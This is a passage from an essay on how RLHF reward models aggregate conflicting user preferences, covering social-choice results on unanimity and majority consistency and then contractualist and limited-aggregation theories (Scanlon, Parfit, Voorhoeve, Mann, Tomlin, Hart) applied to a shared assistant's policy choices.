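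The exponential result for RLHF comes from a different problem. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c. Most people like c best and get a small benefit from a, while a tiny minority like only b. Most of the comparisons developers collect are against c, and both a and b usually lose them. Answer b loses slightly less often because the minority prefers it, so the reward model scores it above a. This ranking matters because the policy can't learn to produce c, the highest-scoring answer. The starting model almost never produces c, and training limits how far the policy can move from that model. Training therefore pushes the policy towards b, which almost nobody wants. So RLHF can sacrifice majorities to minorities as well as the reverse, and in this case average utility collapses.

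RLHF's distortion may have no upper limit if developers choose pairs in a correlated way, so that the first answer in a pair affects which answer appears second. Gölz and colleagues see a similar danger for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These figures are all worst cases over imaginary populations, not estimates of how much deployed assistants lose. The exponential example also requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the starting model would produce. How badly RLHF can do when the two match is an open question. Average utility is a limited standard, which Gölz and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient.

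### Answers that everyone prefers

Unanimity, which economists call Pareto optimality, is a much weaker requirement than maximising the average. If every person prefers one answer to another, the reward model should give the preferred answer a higher score. Borda counts satisfy this, because the preferred answer also does better than the other against every rival. But a practical reward model cannot store a separate score for each possible answer. It computes scores from an answer's features, and this restriction alone can make it violate unanimity.

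In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that unanimity can fail for a wide class of loss functions, including the one normally used in RLHF. Broadly, these are convex losses, where each further increase in the size of a mistake adds at least as much to the loss as the one before.

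Here is a version of their construction with simple numbers. Three answers have two features: a is at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Sixty per cent of people weight both features at 1, so they rank the answers a, b, c. The other 40% weight the first feature at −1 and the second at 0, so they rank them c, b, a. The best-fitting reward model weights the first feature at about 0.27 and the second at 0.

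Suppose we add a near-copy of each answer. The copies of a and b have slightly less of the first feature, and the copy of c is at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups score the copy of c at 0.01 and c itself at 0, so everyone prefers the copy. But the reward model's weights barely change, because disagreements over very different answers still have the most influence on the fit. The copy of c has less of the first feature, which the model rewards, and more of the second, which has almost no weight. The model therefore scores the copy slightly below zero and ranks it below c.

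The fitted model in this example also violates majority consistency. Sixty per cent of people share one complete ranking of the six answers, and a linear reward model could reproduce that ranking exactly, but the fitted model does not.

This result does not show that reward models routinely override unanimous preferences. The two answers in the example are almost identical, so misranking them does people very little harm. The theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas developers usually adjust the features during training. And a large group of annotators is seldom unanimous about anything.

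The last point is weaker when the voters are written principles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle in a method such as Constitutional AI as a voter. With only a few principles, unanimity is common, and a reward that violates it can rank an answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### Repairs and their limits

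Ge and colleagues showed that penalising the reward model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair restores majority consistency, but the model can still reverse a unanimous preference. They also showed that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only which side has the majority on each pair. They then designed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the answers that a linear reward model could place there and chooses the one with the highest count.

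Their rule requires solving a series of small optimisation problems, whereas developers usually train a reward model by reducing a loss. It also ignores how strongly people feel. In the example with X and Y, it would choose X because sixty of the hundred people prefer it, so it comes no closer to maximising the sum.

Hollender and Kraiczy asked whether developers could keep ordinary training and solve the problem by changing something else. More flexible reward models aren't enough by themselves, because unanimity can still fail for polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights. Under suitable assumptions, unanimity holds for linear models if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the answers in each pair are equally far apart, but majority consistency can still fail under these conditions.

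The fix is therefore to choose the comparisons differently. In the example with near-copies, comparisons between very different answers outweighed the one comparison on which everybody agreed. An even spread of equal-length comparisons would prevent that. A real collection of answers won't be so evenly arranged, but developers might get closer by selecting comparisons or giving some more weight.

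Hollender and Kraiczy mention a reweighted loss from earlier work by Procaccia and colleagues, which was designed to make reward models robust to near-duplicate answers. They do not prove that a reweighted loss can enforce both unanimity and majority consistency, though *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes their work as showing this.

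Dong and colleagues point out that pooled comparisons can also form a cycle, just as majority votes can. For example, two-thirds might favour answer A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. No set of reward model scores can reproduce all three results, because matching the first two requires scoring A well above C, and the third requires scoring C above A.

A reward model with crude features might miss the real difference between the first and third answers, which would hide this conflict. Richer features capture the difference, but they also reveal a cycle that no single score can fit. The researchers split a reward model's error into a part caused by missing distinctions and a part caused by conflicts between the pooled preferences. They show that, under mild assumptions, a richer representation reduces the first part and tends to increase the second.

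In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The increase in error beyond that level presumably reflects limited data or imperfect training. If richer features preserve every distinction that the cruder ones made, a reward model can ignore the extra detail, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting it should do no worse. The cycle is a more basic obstacle, because no amount of detail about the answers can turn its three conflicting results into one consistent score. Even a perfect fit would only reproduce the pooled percentages, which can favour an answer that does not have the highest total.

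### What anonymous comparisons leave out

A better loss function cannot recover information missing from the data. In the earlier example, sixty users prefer X by 2 points and forty prefer Y by 10. In a second group, all 100 users prefer X by 0.114 points. About 53% of the comparisons favour X in both groups, so a training method that uses only anonymous comparisons cannot tell them apart, even though total utility is higher for Y in the first group and for X in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that anonymous comparisons cannot always identify the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data.

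Knowing which answers came from the same person, even without knowing anyone's name, would make it much easier for a developer to tell the two groups apart. Suppose each user makes the comparison twice, choosing independently each time. In the first group, a user's two choices would match about 87% of the time, because Y's supporters almost always pick Y and X's supporters usually pick X. In the second group, they would match only about 50% of the time.

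Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to improve direct preference optimisation. They pair each comparison with another by the same user, which allows an approximate correction towards average utility. Collecting more comparisons from each person isn't enough on its own. Gölz and colleagues found that their lower bound of about β/2 still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when users supply several comparisons, because neither method uses the fact that those answers came from the same person.

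An exact solution is harder. Shirali and colleagues proved that a method that trains the policy directly can guarantee the best average only by discarding every comparison on which types of users disagree, even if developers know how every type would judge every pair. To use all the data, developers would have to train separate reward models for different users and average their scores, which requires more training and storage.

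Detecting disagreement is easier than measuring its strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They tested the models on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which standard applied. The models still detected the conflict between the two standards. Scoring answers by the low end of the predicted range also made one of the models safer. It scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 13% of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. A developer can use a wide range of scores as a sign that an answer divides people, but not to tell which side has more at stake.

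Comparisons are even less use to a developer who wants to protect the worst off, because they don't show how well off anyone is. If every minority user in the running example had 10 more points under all three policies, no comparison would change, and the totals would rank the policies in the same order. But maximin would switch from C to A, because the majority users would be the worst off. Shirali and colleagues conclude that, under mild assumptions, weighted sums are the only way to combine utilities option by option that gives the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with people's preferences. Summation therefore has a practical advantage for developers learning from comparisons, but this doesn't show that a sum is fair.

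Someone who accepts Harsanyi's argument therefore has their own reason to object to current practice. They would want developers to record which comparisons came from the same person and to find out how much is at stake for each group. With seventy majority users and thirty minority users, a defender of summation would choose policy B and a defender of the worst off would choose C. Training on the users' pooled comparisons would favour A, which has the lowest total and the worst outcome for any individual.

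## Justifying a choice to each person by comparing complaints

If a developer trains the shared assistant on policy A, a minority user may ask for a justification that takes her reasons into account. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, sets a test that such a justification must pass.

### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon set out the theory in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Roughly, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The people judging the principles know their own circumstances, unlike those behind the veil of ignorance in Rawls's theory, but they also want principles that others could accept. So, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reasonable person withdraws their objection to a principle that would burden them if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

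The philosopher Derek Parfit, one of the theory's main critics, coined the term "individualist restriction" for the rule that people may object only on their own behalf. Under this rule, a user can't add other users' losses to her own, and ninety users can't combine their small complaints into one large one.

In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can't free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. A utilitarian would have to let the match finish if enough people were watching. Scanlon thought the rescuers should free Jones at once, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as his.

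Suppose one person stands to lose L and each of n others stands to lose a smaller amount b. The comparison is between L and b, so n does not affect the result. On the outweighing test, small benefits to many people can never outweigh a large loss to one. Suikkanen (2004), in *What We Owe to Many*, explains why even billions of viewers make no difference. Nobody experiences their combined enjoyment, so nobody can tell Jones that giving it up would be worse than the shocks.

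In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post written during a World Cup, Bertram (2006) joked that some Harvard philosophers might stop the match, but he doubted that the example appeals to commonly held convictions. The post was not based on a survey.

### Minimising the largest complaint

Suikkanen's wording suggests a formula. He describes the reasonable course as the one whose most serious individual complaint is smallest, relative to the acts available. We can measure a complaint by what a person loses compared with their best available option:

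complaint of person i about option x = (i's highest utility from any available option) − uᵢ(x)

The rule is to choose the option whose largest complaint is smallest. Decision theorists call the same formula minimax regret when it is applied to possible states of the world instead of people. The rule covers losses that are certain. How to measure a complaint about a risk of loss is a separate dispute.

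In the running example, a majority user can get at most 9 points and a minority user at most 7.

| Policy | Complaint of each majority user | Complaint of each minority user | Largest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Policy B wins, and it would still win with ninety million majority users.

Unlike maximin, the complaint rule needs only differences in utility, which people's comparisons can reveal. A developer could therefore estimate complaints in principle, if the comparisons were grouped by person or type of user and the developer assumed that a point of utility benefits everyone equally. Shirali and colleagues' argument that only weighted sums can work with such data applies to rules that combine people's utilities for each option separately, whereas the complaint rule also depends on what other options were available.

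That feature also causes a problem. Suppose the developer considers a fourth policy, D, which gives each majority user 15 points and each minority user nothing.

| Policy | Complaint of each majority user | Complaint of each minority user | Largest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Now A wins. D raises the most that a majority user could get from 9 to 15, which adds 6 points to each majority user's complaint about A, B and C. D isn't chosen, but adding it to the list reduces what each minority user gets from 6 points to 1.

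A defender of the rule could reply that majority users do give up more under B once D is possible. But that doesn't explain why the developer should switch to A, which the minority users find far worse than B. The rule also remains open to manipulation, because anyone who wants A can get it chosen by adding D to the list.

### Why a fixed reward function cannot follow the rule

A reward function gives each answer a score that doesn't depend on which other answers are available. No fixed set of scores can match the complaint rule here, because B must score higher than A when the options are A, B and C, but A must score higher than B when D is added.

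Further training adds new answers to the list of those a model can give, and a new refusal rule removes some. A developer therefore can't work out the complaints once and keep using the largest one, with a minus sign, as the reward. Even if the list never changed, the developer would have to find the best answer for each user among an enormous number of possible ones.

One repair is to fix each person's benchmark in advance. If the benchmarks stay at 9 for majority users and 7 for minority users, adding D changes nothing and B still wins. The reward is then an ordinary function of the option:

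r(x) = the smallest value, over all people i, of uᵢ(x) − bᵢ

where bᵢ is person i's benchmark. The choice of benchmarks now matters a great deal. If everyone had a benchmark of 10, the largest complaints would be 9 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so C would win. With equal benchmarks the rule is simply maximin. A developer would therefore have to justify the benchmarks to each user as well as the policy.

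Another repair is to compare options two at a time and prefer whichever one spares somebody the larger loss. B then beats A whatever else is available. But the comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three people get 0, 1 and 2 points from option X, 2, 0 and 1 from Y, and 1, 2 and 0 from Z. Moving from X to Y gives one person 2 more points and takes 1 from each of the others, so Y beats X. The gains and losses are the same size when moving from Y to Z or from Z to X, so Z beats Y and X beats Z, and no reward function can reproduce that ranking.

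### Contractualism as a computer program

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) assigns strengths to people's reasons instead of scoring options. It uses ASPIC+, a formal system in which a program builds arguments from premises and rules and works out which arguments defeat which others. The framework is meant for household robots and similar agents.

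In their framework, a moral reason links a fact, a value such as privacy, and a person. The reason's weight is how strongly that person thinks the fact promotes or violates the value, and reasons below that person's threshold don't count. Each remaining reason can support an argument for or against an action. The rules are meant to block illegitimate objections, such as when someone complains on her own behalf only because another person would be hurt. When two arguments conflict, the one with the heavier reason wins, regardless of how many arguments are on each side.

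In their worked example, an agent knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3, and the partner's autonomy, which the information would serve, has a weight of 2. Both meet the threshold of 2, so both sides have an argument, but the smoker's is stronger and the agent keeps quiet. It would still keep quiet if ten relatives each had an interest of weight 2 in knowing.

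Marcos-Vidal and colleagues work through this one case by hand and report no experiment, so they show that a program could represent such reasoning but not that its verdicts would be good. They acknowledge that people could exaggerate their weights to win, and that the link between a heavier weight and a reasonable rejection is still informal. They expect designers to set the weights in practice, or systems to infer them from context, so most of the moral judgement would go into determining the weights.

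Ties are another difficulty. Under the framework's definitions, two conflicting arguments of equal weight defeat each other, and the program returns no verdict, even if one person's life is at stake on one side and five people's lives on the other.

A shorter formula comes from Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, who treat ethical theories as ways of reasoning with limited computing power. In their account, utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, while contractualists consider a few people and trace the consequences for each of them much further. They score a course of action under contractualism by

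the minimum, over all people v, of Σₜ γᵗ Uᵥ(s(t))

where s(t) is the state of the world at time t, Uᵥ is person v's welfare in that state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later welfare less weight. The best course of action is the one with the highest minimum.

For a single decision with immediate effects, this is maximin. It selects C in the running example, whereas the complaint rule selects B. The formula depends only on how well off each person ends up, not on what they could have had instead. A person who ends up fairly well off can still have a serious complaint if an alternative would have been far better for her and only slightly worse for anyone else.

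The formula also leaves out every reason that isn't about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that assigns a burden by race with one that assigns the same burden at random. The worst-off person may have the same welfare under both, in which case the formula doesn't distinguish them. But on Scanlon's theory, a person could reject the racist principle because it fails to respect her.

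Kanwal and colleagues also allow a planner to save computation by merging several people into one unit, in which case the minimum protects each unit rather than each person in it. If a developer merged all hundred users and gave the unit their total welfare, the formula would select policy A. Kanwal and colleagues describe their formulas as deliberately schematic caricatures, so it would be unfair to read this one as a serious reconstruction of Scanlon. Still, a developer who used it in a reward function would be implementing something quite different from his theory.

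### Parfit's objections

In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit called Scanlon's book the best on ethics of the 20th century but urged him to give up the individualist restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of the cases Parfit used against this restriction.

In one case, everybody faces 100 days of pain. Doctors can spare a patient called Blue all 100 days, or they can spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. If they help everyone, Blue suffers 90 days more than she had to. If they help only Blue, each of the others suffers 10 days more. Blue has the largest complaint, so under the restriction the doctors should help her alone, even if there are a million others. In another case, everybody will die at 30 unless someone intervenes. One option lets Blue live to 70 and another lets everyone live to 35. Blue again has the largest complaint, because she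 stands to lose 35 years and each of the others only 5. Parfit considered both conclusions clearly false.

Parfit also argued that the restriction can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain, each of the others faces 10, and the doctors can treat either Blue or the others. A utilitarian would treat the others if there were more than ten of them. Parfit thought most people would treat Blue, perhaps however many others there were. In his view, Blue's claim is stronger because she would otherwise be so much worse off, not because her burden is greater. He proposed letting people combine their complaints while giving stronger claims to those who are worse off.

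The running example can't settle which explanation is right, because under policy A the minority users both have the largest loss and end up worst off. The two explanations can be told apart in the cases where everyone starts at the same level, and there the restriction looks much less attractive. These cases count against a rule under which the number of people affected never matters, but they don't support a plain sum, since Parfit himself expected most people to reject its verdict when Blue starts out far worse off.

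In a variant based on Parfit's work, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people suffer agony for a hundred years minus a day. The single person has the larger complaint, so the restriction seems to favour letting the million suffer. A contractualist could reply that the two burdens are equally objectionable, which makes the complaints equal. A utilitarian would answer that a day of agony is terrible however many days came before it. Even if the contractualist's reply succeeds, a contractualist still has to say what to do when complaints are equal.

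### The tie-breaking argument

Suppose the tide is rising, five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one is on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Whichever rock the lifeguard chooses, someone can complain of being left to die. No complaint is stronger than any other, and none of the five may cite the other four deaths. Taurek thought the lifeguard should toss a coin, which would give everyone an equal chance. Most people think the lifeguard should save the five.

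Scanlon tried to reach that conclusion without adding up complaints, using an idea from the philosopher Frances Kamm. With one swimmer on each rock, their claims balance. If a second swimmer is on one of the rocks and the lifeguard may still choose either rock, she can complain that her presence makes no difference, as if her life didn't count. To respect her claim, the lifeguard has to let it break the tie and save the two.

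The philosopher Michael Otsuka, among others, objected that her claim breaks the tie only when combined with the claim of the person beside her. Suikkanen thinks Scanlon can reply that the first two claims cancel out, leaving only hers, and that the lifeguard saves her neighbour too only because they are on the same rock. But Suikkanen accepts that the argument fails, because a coin toss gives the lone swimmer a chance, so nobody's complaint against it is as strong as a complaint against certain death.

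A formal rule could break ties in a similar way. Like leximin, it would compare the second-largest complaints when the largest were equal, and then the third-largest. Saving the five leaves one person with the largest complaint, while saving the one leaves five, so the rule would favor saving the five. It wouldn't help Parfit's million people in agony if their complaints were even slightly smaller than the largest, because it considers the second-largest complaints only after an exact tie.

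### Scanlon's revisions in 2025

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented at New York University in October 2025, Scanlon gives up comparing each person's reason only with the strongest opposing reason. He had thought the problem in the lifeguard case was that his theory gave an unintuitive answer. He now thinks the problem was worse, because ignoring all but one of the opposing reasons conflicts with contractualism's own commitment to take everyone's reasons into account. He also concedes that the new swimmer's complaint in the tie-breaking argument was a criticism of how he had interpreted reasonable rejection, not a further personal reason to reject a principle.

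He still holds that only an individual's personal reasons can justify rejecting a principle, but he changes how much that individual has to take into account. A father deciding whether to stay late at work may have two reasons to go home: his wife wants help with a project, and his daughter wants him to hear her practise. Together they may outweigh his reason to stay, even if neither would do so alone. In the same way, the lone swimmer has to consider what each of the five would lose if he rejected a principle that lets the lifeguard save them. One of their reasons balances his, and the other four make it unreasonable for him to reject the principle.

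Showing that the lifeguard must save the larger group is harder. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C are on the other. W might want to reject a principle that permits saving the three, but he can't claim X, Y and Z's reasons as his own. Scanlon's solution is to count their reasons when considering how W's rejection would affect others. If W rejects the principle, A, B and C die but X, Y and Z live, so the reasons of the first three balance those of the second three. W's own reason is then enough to reject the principle. The same is true of X, Y and Z, so a lifeguard who saved the smaller group would wrong each of the four individually.

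This argument covers only equal burdens. To extend it to unequal burdens, someone would have to say, for instance, how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death. Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh fewer large ones, and he notes that other theories face the same difficulty.

He also revises his explanation of the transmitter room, and now thinks it was a mistake to handle the case by banning aggregation altogether. Reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and the viewers' reasons are not relevant to whether Jones should stay in agony. Relevance depends on more than a reason's size. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken their money for it, but Jones's pain cancels any obligation this created. Routine maintenance does not, so the number of viewers does matter when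 the company schedules it.

The paper also changes how to measure a burden, or at least corrects what Scanlon considers a misreading. Parfit imagined a case in which giving White an organ would shorten Grey's life by a few years and extend White's by many more. If only the burdens in that case mattered, White could reject any principle that let Grey keep his organ. Scanlon replies that people also have reasons to care about living under a principle in general, including the security of knowing that nobody can demand their organs. White's gain would be insecure too, because someone else could later demand the organ from him. Such a complaint is much harder to calculate than the loss of utility from one decision. Scanlon admits that judgements about these reasons may be less clear than the moral conclusions they are supposed to explain.

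Scanlon's revised view no longer guarantees that a minority user can reject policy A in favour of B. If five one-point gains could counterbalance one five-point loss, the ten minority users' reasons would counterbalance those of only fifty of the ninety majority users, and the other forty would still have reasons to want A. But if a small gain in convenience isn't relevant when somebody else can barely follow the answers, the majority's reasons wouldn't add up at all, and the minority user's objection would stand. Scanlon has no general account of relevance, but he regards it as broadly a moral question that depends partly on the relationship between the people involved. For the shared assistant, relevance might depend partly on what the developer had led each group to expect.

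## Counting numbers only among comparable claims

Scanlon gives no general account of when claims are relevant, and defenders of limited aggregation have tried to supply one. They hold that claims add up only when they are close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, motivates the view with two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, which conflicts with a rule based only on the largest individual loss. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of others a very minor harm, which conflicts with summing utilities.

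*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) reports an online survey in which 532 people answered similar questions. About 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but that no number of mild headaches could. Another 31% thought neither could, and only 4% thought both could. Most respondents were philosophy students in London or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, so the results are weak evidence about the general public.

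Some critics distrust the judgement about headaches because nobody can imagine such vast numbers. Mann (2026) defends the judgement against these critics in *The Relevance View*, the abstract of her doctoral thesis. The critics' worry matters less for the shared assistant, where the numbers are only ninety and ten.

### Voorhoeve's rule

Voorhoeve calls his principle Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five clauses:

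1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The right option is the one that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

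The fourth clause needs a standard for "strong enough", and Voorhoeve bases it on how far people may favour themselves. Suppose a woman can use her own medicine either to prevent her own paraplegia or to save a stranger's life. Giving it to the stranger would be admirable, but she may keep it. Claims to be spared paraplegia are therefore relevant to a claim to be saved from death. If the medicine would only spare her a headache, she would have to give it to the stranger, so claims to be spared a headache are irrelevant.

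This gives people with irrelevant claims a reason to accept losing. In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer points out that the woman with the headache can't reasonably complain when someone else saves the stranger, since she herself wasn't allowed to put her headache first.

The philosopher John Halstead objects that a standard like this could be ad hoc, adopted because it gives the desired verdicts. Voorhoeve replies that moral philosophers normally look for principles that explain confident judgements and also fit deeper ideals. His test appeals to something people have independent views about, but it doesn't yield a number, so people could easily disagree about whether a majority user may insist on one more point if a stranger would lose five as a result.

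In the running example, we count a claim as relevant if it is at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim, and we ignore the extra strength that the third clause gives to people who are badly off. Voorhoeve's simple cases allow each person only two possible outcomes, so we have to compare the policies two at a time.

| Comparison | Claim of each of 90 majority users | Claim of each of 10 minority users | Total of relevant claims | Winner |
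|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1, for A | 5, for B | 0 for A, 50 for B | B |
| B or C | 1, for B | 1, for C | 90 for B, 10 for C | B |
| A or C | 2, for A | 6, for C | 0 for A, 60 for C | C |

B wins both of its comparisons. It would beat A even with ninety million majority users, because their claims are too small to count against claims of 5. The number of users does decide between B and C, where everybody has one point at stake. The threshold doesn't have to be one half, since anything above one fifth selects B. At one fifth or less, the majority's claims count and A wins, as it does under a plain sum.

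The rule protects the minority only against small gains to majority users. Policy D, which gives each majority user 15 points and each minority user nothing, beats B by 630 to 60, because the majority's claims of 7 are larger than the minority's claims of 6. It also beats A and C. So on the outweighing test, many people's benefits can outweigh one person's large loss if each benefit is also large.

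### Cycles and the menu of options

Pairwise comparisons don't always produce a winner. Suppose a rescuer can help only one of three groups. The first is one person with a claim of 100, the second is three people with claims of 60 each, and the third is ten people with claims of 35 each.

- The second group beats the first by 180 to 100, because 60 is more than half of 100.
- The third group beats the second by 350 to 180, because 35 is more than half of 60.
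- The first group beats the third by 100 to 0, because 35 is less than half of 100.

As with a cycle in majority votes, no single set of scores can reproduce all three results.

Assigning unusual values to harms before summing them doesn't solve this. Steuwer considers giving a death infinite weight, but then no number of slightly lesser harms could outweigh a single death. He also considers limiting the total value of preventing any one kind of harm, so that even infinitely many headaches add up to less than a death. But the value of preventing severe disabilities would also be limited, so once a rescue prevented enough of them, curing one extra headache would be better than preventing one more disability.

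Voorhoeve's solution is to measure each claim against the strongest competing claim among all the options. The claim of 100 then makes the claims of 35 irrelevant in every comparison, and the rescuer helps the second group, whose claims total 180 against the first person's 100. But if the first person leaves, the claims of 35 become relevant again and the rescuer switches to the third group. The choice between the second and third groups therefore depends on whether the first person is present, even though that person gets no help in either case.

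Voorhoeve defends counting only comparable claims as a matter of respect. He argues that it would be disrespectful to pass over the person with the most at stake to satisfy claims that are trivial beside theirs, but not to satisfy comparable ones. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems caused by cyclic choices.

In *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, Mann (2022) argues that Voorhoeve's solution discards too much. She imagines a choice between saving one person from death, saving 1,000 people from serious injury, and saving 999 from serious injury while also curing a million headaches. The third option beats each of the others in pairwise comparison. But if the death claim makes headaches irrelevant throughout, the second option wins by one injury. Mann accepts that the headaches shouldn't count against the dying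 person, but she sees no reason to ignore them when choosing between the two groups of injured people.

Her other objection applies to the running example. If relevance depends on the whole menu, each person needs one claim per option, measured from some baseline. If the baseline is each user's worst available policy, minority users have claims of 5 to B and 6 to C, and majority users have claims of 2 to A and 1 to B. The majority's claims are then all irrelevant, and C beats B by 60 to 50. Without A on the menu, B would beat C by 90 to 10. Adding A therefore changes the choice from B to C, even though A itself is not chosen, and this leaves each of the ninety majority users a point worse off and each of the ten minority users a point better off.

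Other baselines fail in other cases. For example, measuring a claim from the next-worst outcome can split one person's claim to life into a hundred tiny steps, each no stronger than a claim against a headache. Mann concludes that a claim can only be a reason to choose one option over a specific alternative.

Campbell Brown responds to the cycles by permitting any option in a cycle, but this would sometimes allow a rescuer to cure headaches and let someone die. Mann instead proposes that the rescuer choose an option that loses to no other, if there is one. Otherwise, the rescuer discards any options that rank below the cycle and, for each remaining option, adds up its claims that are relevant to an option that beats it. If several options beat it, the rescuer does this for each of them and keeps the lowest total, then chooses the option with the highest result.

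The first group scores 100 against the second, the second scores 180 against the third, and the third scores 0 against the first, so the rescuer helps the second group. Mann rejects the simpler rule of choosing whichever option loses by the smallest margin. If a death counts for 100, a serious injury for 10 and a headache for 0.1, one death loses to a hundred injuries by 900, and the injuries lose to a million headaches by 99,000, but the headaches lose to the death by only 100. The simpler rule would therefore favour curing the headaches.

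Mann's rule gives more plausible verdicts than Voorhoeve's, but its choice between two options can still depend on whether a third is available. This is true of any rule that follows the pairwise results and picks one winner from a three-way cycle, because one of the losing options would beat the winner if the other were unavailable.

### Groups with mixed claims

In the examples that make limited aggregation attractive, everyone in a group usually has the same claim. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, shows that "the strongest competing claim" becomes ambiguous when claims within a group differ. It could mean the strongest claim in the opposing group or the strongest claim in either group, and both readings lead to strange results.

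The following case applies the first reading to the claim sizes from the three-group example. Group A contains one person with a claim of 100, and group B contains two people with claims of 60, so B wins by 120 to 100. If one person with a claim of 35 then joins A and a billion people with claims of 35 join B, A wins by 135 to 120. The new claim in A counts because it competes with claims of 60, but the new claims in B don't count because they compete with a claim of 100.

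On the second reading, equal claims always get equal treatment, but adding someone to a group can make the group lose. Suppose ten people with claims of 35 are in one boat and three people with claims of 60 are in another. A lifeboat crew should head for the ten, by 350 to 180. Then the crew learns that someone with a claim of 100 is in the boat with the ten. The claims of 35 are too small to count alongside a claim of 100, so the totals become 100 to 180 and the crew has to head for the three instead.

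Tomlin fears that every version of limited aggregation will either treat equal claims unequally or let adding a claim to a group weaken that group's case. He had been prepared to accept the view until he found these cases. Mann adopts the first reading and defends it in other work. A defender could say that equal claims have different effects because they face different competing claims, but the billion people's claims would still not count.

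Steuwer tries to avoid the problem by balancing individual claims one at a time, starting with the strongest, instead of sorting all the claims first. A person with a strong claim can veto the use of claims irrelevant to hers, but only if using them would stop her from getting help. In the case with a billion newcomers, the two claims of 60 already outweigh the claim of 100, so the person with that claim has no veto and B still wins.

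Ties are a further complication. *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* (Hart, 2022) describes a doctor who can save either of two dying people. If saving one of them would also cure someone else's sore throat, Hart thinks the doctor should still toss a coin, because a sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. If saving one would also prevent a hundred other people from each losing a hand, Hart thinks the doctor should save that person, even though no number of lost hands could outweigh a death directly. Hart therefore uses two standards of relevance, a strict one for outweighing a claim to be saved and a looser one for outweighing a claim to an equal chance.

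Tomlin also doubts that the view applies to ordinary budgets. Suppose a hospital has $1 million, two patients need operations costing $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills costing a tenth of a cent each. No two claims conflict, because the hospital could satisfy any pair. The claims therefore don't compete under Voorhoeve's second clause, even though the hospital can't help everyone. A developer who divides an engineering budget between groups of users has the same problem. A shared policy is closer to Voorhoeve's cases, since its users can't have both A and B.

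### Horton's dilemma

The philosopher Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every form of limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. Hart's *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) presents the dilemma with four levels of harm: death, paraplegia, loss of a limb and loss of a finger. Two claims at one level balance one claim at the level above, and a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels higher. Giving the four harms weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 captures these assumptions.

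A hospital can treat only one of two wards. The first has one dying patient, and the second has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger. Losing a finger is irrelevant when weighed against a death, so the hospital chooses the first ward. Then a hundred patients facing paraplegia join the first ward, and five facing the loss of a limb join the second. Some versions of limited aggregation weigh the five limbs against the death, and the limbs outweigh it by 10 to 8. They then weigh the thousand fingers against the hundred cases of paraplegia, and the fingers outweigh them by 1,000 to 400. The hospital switches to the second ward, although the first gained more patients, each with a stronger claim. Hart agrees with Horton that this result is devastating.

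A version that stays with the first ward has the other problem. If the hospital made the two decisions separately, it would save the limbs rather than prevent the death, and save the fingers rather than prevent the paraplegia. If it made them together, it would choose the two groups it had rejected separately. This violates Hart's principle of Weak Additivity: if one option is better than a second, and a third is better than a fourth, then the first and third together should be better than the second and fourth together.

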